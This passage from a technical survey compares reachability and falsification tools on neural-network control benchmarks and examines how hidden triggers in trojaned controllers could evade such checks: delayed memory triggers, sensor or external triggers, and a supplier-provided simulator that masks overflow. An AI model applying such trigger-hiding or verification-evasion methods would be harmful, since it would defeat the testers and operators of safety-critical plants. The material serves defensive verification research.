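| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | 4 ft in altitude, four climb rates | 2 V, 2 F, under 1 each | 2 V, 2 F, under 1 each | – | 2 V, 2 F, under 1 each |
| Cart (TORA), ReLU network | 4 | 20 | 0.1 in each | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 65.6 |
| Cart (TORA), tanh network | 4 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.1 |
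| Cart (TORA), sigmoid network | 4 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.1 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 0.01 to 0.05 | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 20 | 0.3 in each | ? 5.6 | V 67.3 | – | V 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | 20 | 0.3 in each | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.4 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 0.2 in two, two fixed | V 411.6 | V 134.9 | – | ? |
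| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 0.2 in two, two fixed | V 2.3 | V 22.5 | V 32.6 | V 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 36 m in two, 0.56 m/s in two | ? 95.0 | – | – | ? 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 0.1 to 0.2 | V 227.2, smaller set | ? 6.5 | – | – |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 20 m, 1 m, 0.2 m/s in two, two fixed | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.1 | V 0.5 |
| Rotating body (Attitude) | 6 | 30 | 0.01 in each | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | unclear | V 7.2 |
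| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 1.0 in six, six fixed | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 0.8 in six, six fixed | V 33.4 | V 3,465.8 | – | ? 9.5 |

The immrax result on the rotating body is unclear because the competition report's table lists a violation but its text describes a proof. immrax also treats the network as updating continuously, so its verdicts apply to slightly different control loops.

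State dimension alone predicts these results poorly. For plants with four state variables, proofs took from 0.04 s to almost 14 minutes. The only two benchmarks that no tool fully proved or falsified, docking and the cart-pole, also have four variables, while CORA proved the twelve-variable quadrotor safe in 33 s.

The initial sets explain part of this. The rotating body's initial box has a volume of only 10⁻¹². The quadrotor starts level and without rotation, so only six of its twelve variables vary in its initial set.

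An obvious fault is also not much harder to find when the system has many state variables. On the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and reached a violation within seven control steps.

### Twelve variables on the quadrotor

The quadrotor's network has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s and keep it there. The three position coordinates and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4.

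CORA proved this for the whole initial set. Two years earlier, it had needed 215 s for the same benchmark, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). CROWN-Reach took 3,466 s and had to cut the set into 1,024 pieces, dividing each position coordinate into eight intervals and one of the velocities into two.

The position coordinates do not appear on the right-hand side of the plant's equations of motion, so they can affect later motion only through the network's commands. CROWN-Reach still made most of its cuts in those coordinates, so the cuts probably served mainly to tighten the bounds on the network.

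Cutting each of the six starting intervals into eight would give 262,144 pieces, which would take about ten days to compute at the same rate. If the angles and rotation rates also varied at the start and had to be cut the same way, there would be 69 billion pieces, which would take more than 7,000 years.

JuliaReach's bounds were too loose for the full initial set. It proved the requirement only for a box 1 percent as wide in each of the six variables, or

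0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹²

of the volume. Covering the rest with boxes of that size would take a trillion proofs of about 10 s each, or roughly 300,000 years in sequence. That figure is probably much too pessimistic, because nothing in the report suggests that this was the largest box JuliaReach could prove. If it could handle boxes twice as wide in all six variables, it would need 64 times fewer of them. In high dimensions, a moderate difference in the tightness of the bounds can therefore decide whether a proof takes seconds or is out of reach.

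### Control steps matter more than seconds

The docking benchmark lasts 40 s and has 40 control steps. The cart-pole lasts only 10 s, but its network issues a command every 0.02 s, which makes 500 steps. A reachability tool has to bound the network's output at every step, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on the cart-pole because of its high control frequency.

Suppose each step makes the computed set 1 percent wider relative to the true set. After 50 steps it is 1.6 times as wide as the true set, and after 500 steps it is about 145 times as wide. With 2 percent per step, the factors are 2.7 and 20,000. Simulating the same loop for 500 steps takes only ten times as long as for 50.

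CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers only 40 percent of each of the four starting intervals, or 0.4⁴ = 2.6 percent of the volume of the starting set. This gap is far smaller than JuliaReach's on the quadrotor. Three boxes of that size span each interval, so 81 boxes would cover the whole set and take about five hours at 227 s each. But CORA might fail on some of the outer boxes, which start further from balance.

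The cart-pole is hard to verify because of its strict requirement as well as the number of steps. From 8 s to 10 s, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and angle each start in an interval 0.2 wide, so the computed set has to shrink by a factor of 100 in both dimensions. A looser requirement might have been provable over the same 500 steps.

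GoTube, a tool in the 2024 competition, covered the full cart-pole set in 40 s. It builds an enclosure for each moment from simulated runs instead of from the previous enclosure, so errors do not accumulate. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list its result at only 90 percent confidence, and a guarantee based on sampled runs can miss a narrow trigger.

### A four-variable plant with a difficult requirement

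In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one. Its four state variables are two position coordinates and two velocities, and its equations of motion are linear. Its speed must stay below a limit that depends on the distance to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the unsafe set has a curved boundary. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the suite.

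The starting margin is also very thin. Both coordinates start between 70 and 106 m, so the smallest starting distance is 99 m, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. Each velocity component can be as high as 0.28 m/s in either direction, so the top speed is 0.396 m/s. A spacecraft heading for the target at full speed from the inner corner starts only 0.007 m/s below the limit. The limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer, and without braking it would exceed the limit after roughly ten seconds. A tool therefore has to show that the network brakes in time, with almost no room for error in its bounds.

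JuliaReach proved the requirement for a smaller set of starting states, with the range of both velocities halved. This set still has a quarter of the original volume. Its top speed is 0.198 m/s, and its smallest margin is about 28 times as large as the original set's.

CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed sets expanded rapidly, so the bounds were already poor before CORA compared them with the requirement. The curved boundary therefore does not fully explain CORA's result. The network, which had two layers of 256 tanh neurons, may have contributed to the expansion.

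### Steep controllers need smaller pieces

The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of the controller. A robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and the benchmark's designers trained two networks of the same size for the task. One learned from individual states, and the other learned through set-based training, which adjusts the weights using the network's response to a set of nearby states.

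CORA took 412 s to prove the ordinary network safe, about 180 times the 2.3 s it took for the network with set-based training. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the other, and JuliaReach proved only the network with set-based training safe. The plant, initial set and horizon were the same, so the difference comes from the weights. In 2024, CORA could not prove the ordinary network safe, but it now does so by repeatedly splitting the set.

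Set-based training favors networks whose commands change little when the state changes a little. A strong trigger in a narrow region instead makes the command change sharply. The tank's hidden rule, for example, changes the command by more than 4 m within a few centimetres of water level. The navigation result suggests that a steep hidden region would slow a proof and force the tool to use smaller pieces, though nobody in the competition tested a trojaned controller.

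#### How small the pieces have to be

In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate how small the intervals must be for one common method. Most tools replace a smooth nonlinear function with a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function best at the center of an interval, and add a bound on the error. Xie and Alanwar apply this method to a sigmoid gate, 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), a soft switch that gets steeper as τ gets smaller.

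They prove that, for a tight error limit and a polynomial of high degree, the interval can extend no further from its center than about

√(m² + π²τ²)

where m is the distance from the center to the switching point. Adding more terms to the polynomial does not remove this cap, and beyond it the error grows with each added term.

If the edge of the tank's trigger is blurred with τ = 1 cm, an interval centered on the edge can extend about 3.1 cm each way, while one centered a metre away can extend about a metre. The pieces have to be small only near the edge, so a tool that chooses its cuts well needs about eight halvings of the tank's 8.5 m range to make them small enough. An edge that runs diagonally through many variables is much harder to handle, because small pieces have to cover the whole surface. If each piece spans a hundredth of the range in each variable, a diagonal edge through four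 variables can require on the order of a million pieces.

Chebyshev polynomials remove the cap because they fit the function across the whole interval, and they can cover any width if their degree rises roughly in proportion to it. Xie and Alanwar followed the same initial set with Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials on two simple oscillators. The Taylor-based sets blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev-based sets stayed tight enough to prove the requirement.

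Those initial sets were chosen to lie between the limits of the two methods, and the overall gain was smaller than the example suggests. On loops of this type, the Chebyshev method could start from sets 9 to 22 percent wider than the other method could. The largest gain in width was 67 percent, on the TORA cart with a neural controller. If the box widens by that much in all four dimensions, its volume becomes almost eight times as large.

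These results apply to smooth functions. A ReLU network has no such cap, but the bounds are still loose wherever a piece crosses the edge of a steep region.

#### A limit on steepness forces triggers to be wide

A tester can also measure steepness. Suppose a tool proves that the tank's command never changes by more than 1 m for each metre of water level. The normal controller has a slope of 0.2, well within this limit. To overflow the tank from 5.05 m with a setpoint of 3.05 m, the command must be at least 3.95 m, compared with a normal value of −0.4 m. Under the slope limit, the command would then have to differ from the normal one at every level from about 1.4 m to the top of the initial set, so almost any test with that setpoint would reveal the difference.

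A buyer could therefore ask for a controller with a proven slope limit, which would rule out triggers that are both narrow and strong. But some legitimate controllers have to switch abruptly, and their limit would have to be too high to help.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The competition's networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No controller has more inputs or outputs than the one in the airplane benchmark, which reads 12 numbers and sends the plant six commands. All the networks are feedforward, so they keep no memory from one step to the next.

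The initial sets are small as well. Covering a range ten times as wide as the benchmark's in each of the six quadrotor variables that vary would take a million boxes of the benchmark's size, or about a year at CORA's speed. Boxes far from the target altitude might also fail because the controller cannot reach the goal from there in 5 s.

The organizers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and the verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster on proofs that were already possible. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 s to 66 s for the TORA cart with the ReLU network. Extending the proofs to larger initial sets requires tighter bounds, because the number of pieces grows much faster than computing speed.

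### Falsification depends on what the tester varies

Each falsification run follows one trajectory, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon and depends little on the width of the initial set. The size of the search depends on how many starting values and control points the tester varies.

The F-16 model in the falsification competition has 16 continuous state variables, but the tools search only the three initial angles. Extending the 15 s horizon would not add variables to the search. Khandait and colleagues list four search methods that each found a crash in all ten runs, after 46 to 389 simulations on average. Part-X found no crashes and again reported a violating volume of zero.

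When the tester also varies an input signal, a longer horizon can add values to search over. In the benchmark with a line of five cars, the lead car's throttle and brake can each change every 5 s for 100 s, so the tester must choose 40 values. Doubling the horizon would raise that to 80.

The difficulty of a search depends more on the share of tests that lead to a violation than on the number of dimensions, so a larger search is not necessarily harder. With those 40 numbers, random sampling found violations of four of the six requirements in every run, after 12 to 37 simulations on average. The steam condenser has only 20 numbers, but no tool found a violation of its requirement in 2026.

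The F-16 search varies the starting values of only 3 of the 16 state variables. The other 13 always start at the same values, so a trigger that requires, say, an unusual airspeed can switch on only if a run happens to reach that speed. Varying all 16 starting values would close this gap, but it would spread the same number of tests over a much larger space.

### Which method covers more

Suppose a trigger requires each of k starting values to be in a particular tenth of its range. A random run meets all k conditions with probability 10⁻ᵏ. For branch and bound, halving each variable's range five times is enough to produce a box entirely inside the trigger. The table compares the work each method needs, ignoring runs that enter the trigger only after they start.

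| Values in the trigger | Random runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Boxes if the bounds are tight away from the trigger | Smallest boxes if every piece needs cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 41 | 1 million |
| 6 | 3 million | 61 | 1.1 billion |
| 12 | 3 trillion | 121 | 10¹⁸ |

Reachability analysis outperforms random testing at every problem size when its bounds are tight, because it can discard large safe regions at once. If the bounds are loose, it needs more boxes than random testing needs runs, and each box takes longer to compute than a simulation. Its advantage therefore depends on how tight the bounds remain as state variables and control steps are added.

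Variables unrelated to the trigger also affect the two methods differently. If a trigger depends on two variables, a random search is as likely to hit it on a plant with 30 variables as on a plant with two. A reachability tool, however, may also have to split the ranges of some of the other 28 variables to keep its bounds tight.

#### Up to about five state variables

Reachability analysis generally covers more here. At least one tool settled each benchmark of this size except docking and the full cart-pole set. Grid-based value functions are also practical at this size. A proof can cover triggers that random testing would need millions of runs to find, provided the initial set includes them.

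#### From six to about twelve

Reachability tools can prove small initial sets safe, sometimes in seconds, while simulation can sample the whole operating domain but leaves gaps. It makes sense to use proofs for the states where a failure would do the most damage, or where an attacker could most easily steer the plant, and to search the rest by simulation. The choice of tool can matter more than the number of variables, as it did for the quadrotor.

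#### Dozens of state variables

For an arbitrary network on a plant of this size, simulation covers much more than reachability analysis. Xu and colleagues report that reachability analysis for neural controllers still scales only to limited dimensions and horizons. Part of the reason is the size of the polynomials it uses. A degree-4 polynomial in time and 12 state variables has up to 2,380 terms, and one in time and 72 state variables has up to about 1.35 million.

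Shen and Chou avoid this growth by keeping only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so the calculation grows with the square of the dimension. They report tests with up to 72 dimensions. They also train the models and controllers to have small reachable sets, and start from a narrow range of uncertainty around the current state. A tester given a finished network has neither advantage.

The other results at this scale offer weaker guarantees. The sets that Nath and colleagues computed for a 28-variable swimming robot hold with a stated probability, and learned value functions for 80 variables have measurable errors. Simulation cannot rule out a trigger with several narrow conditions. On a large plant, a tester can therefore find common faults and bound their frequency, but usually cannot exclude a carefully placed trojan.

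### Power grids and process plants

Infrastructure plants often have many more state variables than the robots and vehicles in the competitions. Reachability analysis has had some success on power grids. *Power System CBFs* (2026), a paper on safety methods for grid control, describes analyses of two standard test grids with 14 and 30 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). On the 30-bus grid, the analysis verified voltage limits, recovery after a disturbance and operation with variable renewable generation without simplifying the model.

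A grid model combines differential equations for the generators with algebraic equations for the power flows, which must balance at every instant. The 30-bus study handled this combination with compositional analysis, which examines parts of the system separately and bounds their effects on one another. This can keep the computation from growing exponentially with the size of the whole grid. *Power System CBFs* concludes that the approach is feasible for grids of moderate size, but national transmission grids have thousands of buses.

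These analyses concern the grid itself. If a neural network controlled the grid, a tool would also have to bound the network's commands at every control step, as it does for the quadrotor. The same division into parts might still work if each network controls one generator and reads mostly local measurements. A single network that reads the whole grid would connect all the parts and remove much of the benefit of dividing them.

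The steam condenser is the only process plant in the two competitions, and neither competition includes a water network. The condenser's controller is recurrent, so a reachability tool would have to treat its memory as additional state variables. A trigger could also depend on a sequence of readings stored in that memory, and a search over starting states alone would not find it.

Slow plants have one advantage, because the number of control steps matters more than the number of hours. The learned data-center controller issues a command every two to five minutes, so a day takes 288 to 720 steps, about as many as ten seconds of the cart-pole. But it has about 80 inputs, compared with five for the cart-pole, and its developers had no accurate model of the heat flows to analyze.

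## From a violating trajectory to a finding of tampering

A counterexample proves that the modeled loop can become unsafe, but it does not show why. In the 2026 verification competition, the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum violated their requirements, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either controller.

Clean controllers can even break a safety limit more often than backdoored ones do when the trigger is absent. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases, which otherwise stood at random positions. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, and the average cost per run should not exceed 25. Of nine clean controllers trained to respect that limit, four exceeded it, with averages from 26.2 to 32.2. Of 45 backdoored controllers, one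 exceeded it without the trigger and 41 did with it.

Costs varied widely between runs, so some of the four clean controllers may have exceeded the limit by chance. Even so, a tester who saw only trigger-free runs would have suspected the wrong controllers. The backdoor training pushed the robots away from unsafe actions when the trigger was absent, which probably made them more cautious than the originals.

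An attacker can also cause a violation without modifying the network. *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) computes perturbations that, when applied at critical moments, make controllers trained for safety violate STL requirements. Such attacks exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves in the controller.

### Checks on a counterexample

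#### Replaying the run

An analyst can replay the violating run on a plant model that a different team built. If the violation disappears, the original model may have been wrong, or a small difference between the models may have caused the run to miss a narrow trigger.

On the fictional water tank, a run from 5.5 m with a setpoint of 3.05 m reaches 5.01 m after one step, which is inside the trigger region. If the second model includes a leak that lowers the level by 2 cm per step, the same run reaches 4.99 m and misses the region. With the leak, a run from 5.55 m reaches 5.03 m, and the tank then overflows. The analyst should therefore also replay the run from nearby starting states, and give the network the exact readings recorded just before the violation, since its command for those readings does not depend on any plant model.

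The analyst can also run an independently trained controller from the same start to see whether the situation itself is difficult. In the *PNAct* experiments, putting the vases in the trigger arrangement changed the average cost of the nine untampered controllers by at most 3.2. For one backdoored controller, the cost rose from 22.9 to 55.2. A difference like that indicates a defect in the suspect controller, but the defect could be accidental.

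#### The size and edges of the violating region

To measure the region, the analyst changes one reading at a time until the command returns to normal, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last abnormal value and the first normal one. On the tank, ten halvings locate each edge to within 1 cm. Measuring the 10 by 10 cm square takes about 40 network evaluations and no simulation.

An isolated patch of abnormal commands surrounded by normal ones is more suspicious than a violation at the edge of the initial set, where the controller may be operating beyond what it learned. The airplane's violating run, for example, started at that edge, with every variable at its highest value. But narrow faults with sharp edges can also arise by accident, as when the robot steered toward an obstacle because its headings jumped from 2π to 0.

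Some planted triggers are broad and cover states near hazards. In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024) trained simulated robots to misbehave whenever they came within 0.3 distance units of a hazard. This misbehavior would look like poor obstacle avoidance to an analyst.

Attackers can also sharpen the boundary between inputs that trigger a backdoor and inputs that don't. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes driving agents whose trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles. The training included similar movements that must not activate the backdoor, so a test that nearly matches the trigger may produce completely normal driving.

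#### The command and the network's activations

The recorded commands help show whether the network or the plant caused the violation. If the commands change smoothly while the plant drifts into danger, the controller may be too weak or too slow. On the tank, the jump from −0.49 m to +4.2 m suggests that the network caused the violation. But legitimate commands can also jump, and a trojan with a mild effect may not cause a jump.

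*BehaviorGuard* reports that backdoored policies have a different distribution of actions from clean ones. Statistics over many commands might therefore reveal a trojan even if each command looks reasonable on its own. The comparison needs a clean controller as a reference, and a buyer may not have one.

An analyst with access to the network can also check whether its neurons respond unusually. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, classifiers trained only on normal episodes detected up to 92 percent of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms on 3 percent of normal ones. At those rates, if one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, there would be more than 30 false alarms for each triggered episode detected. An unusual pattern is also weak evidence of tampering because an untampered network can respond unusually to an unfamiliar state.

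#### The training data

The network may have extrapolated badly if the training data contains no examples near the violation, but this is much less likely if the data contains many nearby examples with safe commands. Suppose the tank's developers trained the controller on 100,000 examples spread evenly over the input space. About 20 of them would lie in the trigger region, all with commands close to −0.4 m, so a network that commands +4.2 m there contradicts its training data.

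Poisoned training can leave evidence in the training logs. Jiang and colleagues altered at most 200,000 of ten million training steps, or 2 percent. In their set-up, the normal reward at each step is a robustness value, so an analyst with the full logs and the STL formula could recompute the rewards and look for mismatches. But a supplier who had planted the backdoor would be unlikely to hand over honest logs.

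Clean data does not rule out tampering, because an attacker can add a trojan after training, as Younesi and colleagues did with the shop robot. The analyst can check for this by comparing the deployed network with an archived copy, or by training new networks on the same data. If the retrained networks show the same violation, the cause is probably in the data or the design. Poisoned data and a badly represented angle would both give that result.

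These checks can show that a controller has a narrow, abrupt error that its training data does not explain. Proving that someone put it there requires evidence about how the network was made, such as altered training records or a deployed file that differs from the archived one.

### Triggers outside the plant state

A search can find a trigger only if it varies the quantities the trigger depends on. Many searches vary only the plant's starting state, but a controller may also read setpoints, a clock and sensors that can be wrong. For example, the shop robot's trojan also reads the target point.

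If a controller reads the date, a trigger can be set for a particular day. Simulations that all start on the same date will miss it, and so will a proof that treats the date as constant. The analyst needs to treat the clock as another input with its own range.

Sensors cause a similar problem. A simulator normally computes their readings from the plant's true state, so it never produces combinations that only a faulty or manipulated sensor could give. Jiang and colleagues call a trigger active if someone has to alter a reading to set it off. In their tests, the active trigger was an acceleration reading of 5. They call the trigger near a hazard passive because the robot can set it off just by going there. Searching for runs close to hazards would lead a falsification tool toward this passive trigger, whereas on the tank, robustness leads the search away from the trigger.

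The search can also include a controller's perceptual inputs. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) combined an STL falsifier with a separate analyzer for the neural network that interprets a car's surroundings, to look for perception errors that make an automatic emergency braking system fail.

Published triggers use many kinds of input. In the 2024 study of neural activations, the trigger in the video game Breakout was a missing tile that the game's rules cannot produce in practice, and the trigger in a grid world was a cross of lava squares. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes triggers as temporal-logic formulas over a series of outside inputs, such as a customer's requests to a cloud provider. The table shows which of these triggers a search would cover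 if it varied only the controlled system's state.

| Trigger | Covered? | What the search would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Robot close to a hazard | Yes | Nothing |
| Robot near its charging station | Yes | The target point, if the trigger depends on it |
| Acceleration reading of 5 | No | Readings that disagree with the true motion |
| Arrangement of five vases | No | The position of every vase |
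| Cross of lava squares | No | The layout of the grid |
| Missing tile in Breakout | No | Game states that normal play cannot produce |
| Movement of other vehicles | No | The other vehicles' trajectories |
| Series of customer requests | No | An external signal with enough separate values |

The boundary depends on the model. A search over the state would cover the trigger that Li and colleagues studied on the ring road, but only because their model includes the speed of the car ahead.

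Adding variables makes the search much larger. Five vases have ten coordinates. If the trigger required each to be within a particular tenth of its range, random arrangements would activate it about once in ten billion tries, or once in 83 million if the vases were interchangeable. An analyst who varied the robot's starting position but kept the vases fixed would never find the trigger.

#### A simulator from the same supplier

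A plant model can also omit the behavior that makes a trigger dangerous. Suppose the supplier of the trojaned tank controller also provides the simulator, which never lets the level rise above 8.9 m. A run through the trigger region then has a robustness of 0.1 instead of about −0.25, so a falsification tool finds no violation. A reachability tool that uses the same equations could prove the loop safe.

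An independent plant model would reveal the cap, but operating records would not, because the real tank normally stays below 8.5 m. A limit on jumps in the command would also detect the hidden rule, since the network still commands +4.2 m.

The model of the network also has limits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that rounding can make a proof about an ideal network fail for the deployed one.

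### Controllers with memory

The numbers that a recurrent controller carries from one control step to the next are its hidden state, or memory. For one layer of ReLU neurons, the update is

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

where h is the memory, x is the plant state, and W, V and b are fixed weights. The command depends on hₜ, so two runs in the same plant state can receive different commands. To predict the loop, the analyst has to follow x and h together. A plant with four state variables and a controller with eight memory units make a loop with twelve.

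Suppose the tank's controller has one memory value m, which starts at 0 when the controller is switched on and grows by 0.01 at every control step. The hidden rule does not apply until m reaches 1, after 100 steps. A single ReLU neuron connected to itself can count like this, so a controller without a clock can still delay its trigger.

If a tester resets the memory to zero before each run, no run will ever overflow, because by step 100 the level has settled at the setpoint, far from the trigger region. Even a proof for every horizon would miss the hidden rule. In service, however, the memory carries over when an operator chooses a new setpoint, so a later run can start with m above 1 and overflow. The analyst can cover this case by including the starting memory in the initial set. That may cause false alarms, because a network with many memory units may never reach most combinations of their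 values.

Zhang and Xu (March 2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for loops with memory. They represent the sets as hybrid zonotopes:

1. Represent the current plant states and the previous memory values as hybrid zonotopes with shared factors. This prevents the calculation from combining the plant state of one run with the memory of another.
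2. Apply the weights and the ReLU neurons. Each unstable neuron adds one binary factor.
3. After t steps, keep each starting state paired with the state it leads to.
4. For the forward reachable set, keep only the pairs that start in the initial set. For the backward reachable set, keep only those that end in the unsafe set.

Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers, a plant with four state variables. One recurrent network with four memory units imitated the plant, and another with eight imitated a conventional controller. By the fifth state in the sequence, nine neurons were unstable, giving up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The backward calculation identified the starting states that led into a small unsafe region.

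Longer horizons would be much harder. If each step added two more unstable neurons, 100 steps would produce about 200 binary factors. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit how many neurons the calculation represents exactly. It uses looser bounds for the rest, starting with the neurons where loosening adds the least error.

They compute the sets with all memory values starting at zero, although they state that the method extends to other values. The sets are also exact only for the network that imitates the plant, so they omit any behavior of the real plant that this network does not reproduce.

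### Proving that a classifier has no backdoor

It would be more direct to prove that a network contains no backdoor at all. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, attempted this for image classifiers. Their triggers are small patches that make the classifier choose the attacker's label, whatever else is in the image. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a patch size and a target label. At each possible position, let the pixels in the patch take any value and keep the rest of the image unchanged.
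2. Compute linear bounds on the network's outputs, and from them the conditions under which the target label could win.
3. Combine these conditions for K random images. If no patch can satisfy them all, no patch works on every image in the group.
4. Repeat with new groups until a statistical test can decide whether a patch with a given success rate could exist.

If a patch works on at least 90 percent of images, it works on all five images in at least about 59 percent (0.9⁵) of all possible five-image groups. Such a patch cannot exist if more than 41 percent of these groups have no working patch. The statistical test uses a sample of groups to estimate the share with no working patch.

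On handwritten digits with 3 by 3 pixel patches, Pham and Sun verified three of six networks for all ten labels at this setting. They also poisoned 45 networks. The attack worked well enough on 33 of them, and the method recovered the trigger in all 33. With a success rate of 80 percent, the method also found patches for two labels in a network that nobody had tampered with, so even for classifiers, a working trigger does not prove tampering.

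The method does not transfer directly to control. A controller usually outputs a continuous command with no target label, and whether that command is dangerous depends on the plant's state. The trigger may also be a combination of all the readings, so there is no separate background to keep unchanged, as there is in an image. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary freely with the rest of the input.

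The required success rate is another obstacle. On the trojaned tank, the closest equivalent to a patch is the setpoint of 3.05 m, which causes an immediate overflow from 1.2 percent of starting levels and an overflow within five steps from about 10 percent. A proof that no setpoint causes an overflow from at least 90 percent of starting levels would be correct but would not reveal the hidden rule.

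An analyst might be able to adapt the method to triggers in a single sensor channel, such as the acceleration reading of 5. The analyst could let the channel take any value and check whether one value leads to dangerous commands in most plant states.

### The missing test on trojaned controllers

No published study appears to have run falsification or reachability tools on deliberately trojaned controllers. Evidence about how well these tools would find a trigger therefore comes from clean benchmarks and from calculations like those for the tank.

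*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It searches in simulation for a sequence of opponent moves that makes a trojaned agent perform badly. The search builds a tree of possible moves, choosing each new one either at random or close to the most damaging move so far. It detected the backdoor in more than 99 percent of cases on a simulated humanoid task.

Chen and colleagues measure damage by the agent's reward, without temporal logic or reachable sets. They acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. They observe that trojaned agents typically start to deviate as the trigger gradually takes effect, which gives the search a signal to follow. The tank's trigger gives no such signal, so the 99 percent figure is weak evidence about triggers of that kind.

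Four years earlier, in *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to act as the opponent and provoke failures. They watched the agent for 50 more steps after each attempt because the drop in reward took time to show. They noticed that trojaned agents did badly even against opponents that stood still or moved at random, so those triggers were probably not well hidden.

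The test problems also differ from those used for control tools. *PolicyGuard* (2026), another defense, uses three Atari games and four contests between simulated bodies. Such games have scores and winners but usually lack the plant equation and safety limit that a reachability tool could use.

An experiment to fill the gap could start from benchmarks that the tools can already verify, such as the single pendulum, the TORA cart, the cruise control and the quadrotor. For each one, researchers would train three groups of controllers with the same architecture:

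- clean controllers
- trojaned controllers, with triggers that differ in width, number of conditions and sharpness
- controllers with accidental faults, caused for example by gaps in the training data or a badly represented angle

Some triggers should depend on setpoints, sensor readings or memory. Before testing, the researchers would confirm that every trigger causes a violation and that the trojaned controllers otherwise perform normally. The people running the tools would not know which controller belongs to which group.

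Each falsification tool could have the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations, with random sampling as the baseline. The reachability tools would run on the same computer with the same time limit. The researchers would record the violations found, the verdicts and the computing time. If a tool returned "unknown" equally often for clean and trojaned controllers, its verdicts would not help to detect triggers.

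If analysts examined sixty clean controllers and made no false accusations, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the false-accusation rate is below about 5 percent. The group with accidental faults would be the hardest test. Analysts would use the size of the region, the jump in the command and the training data to judge whether someone had planted each violation.
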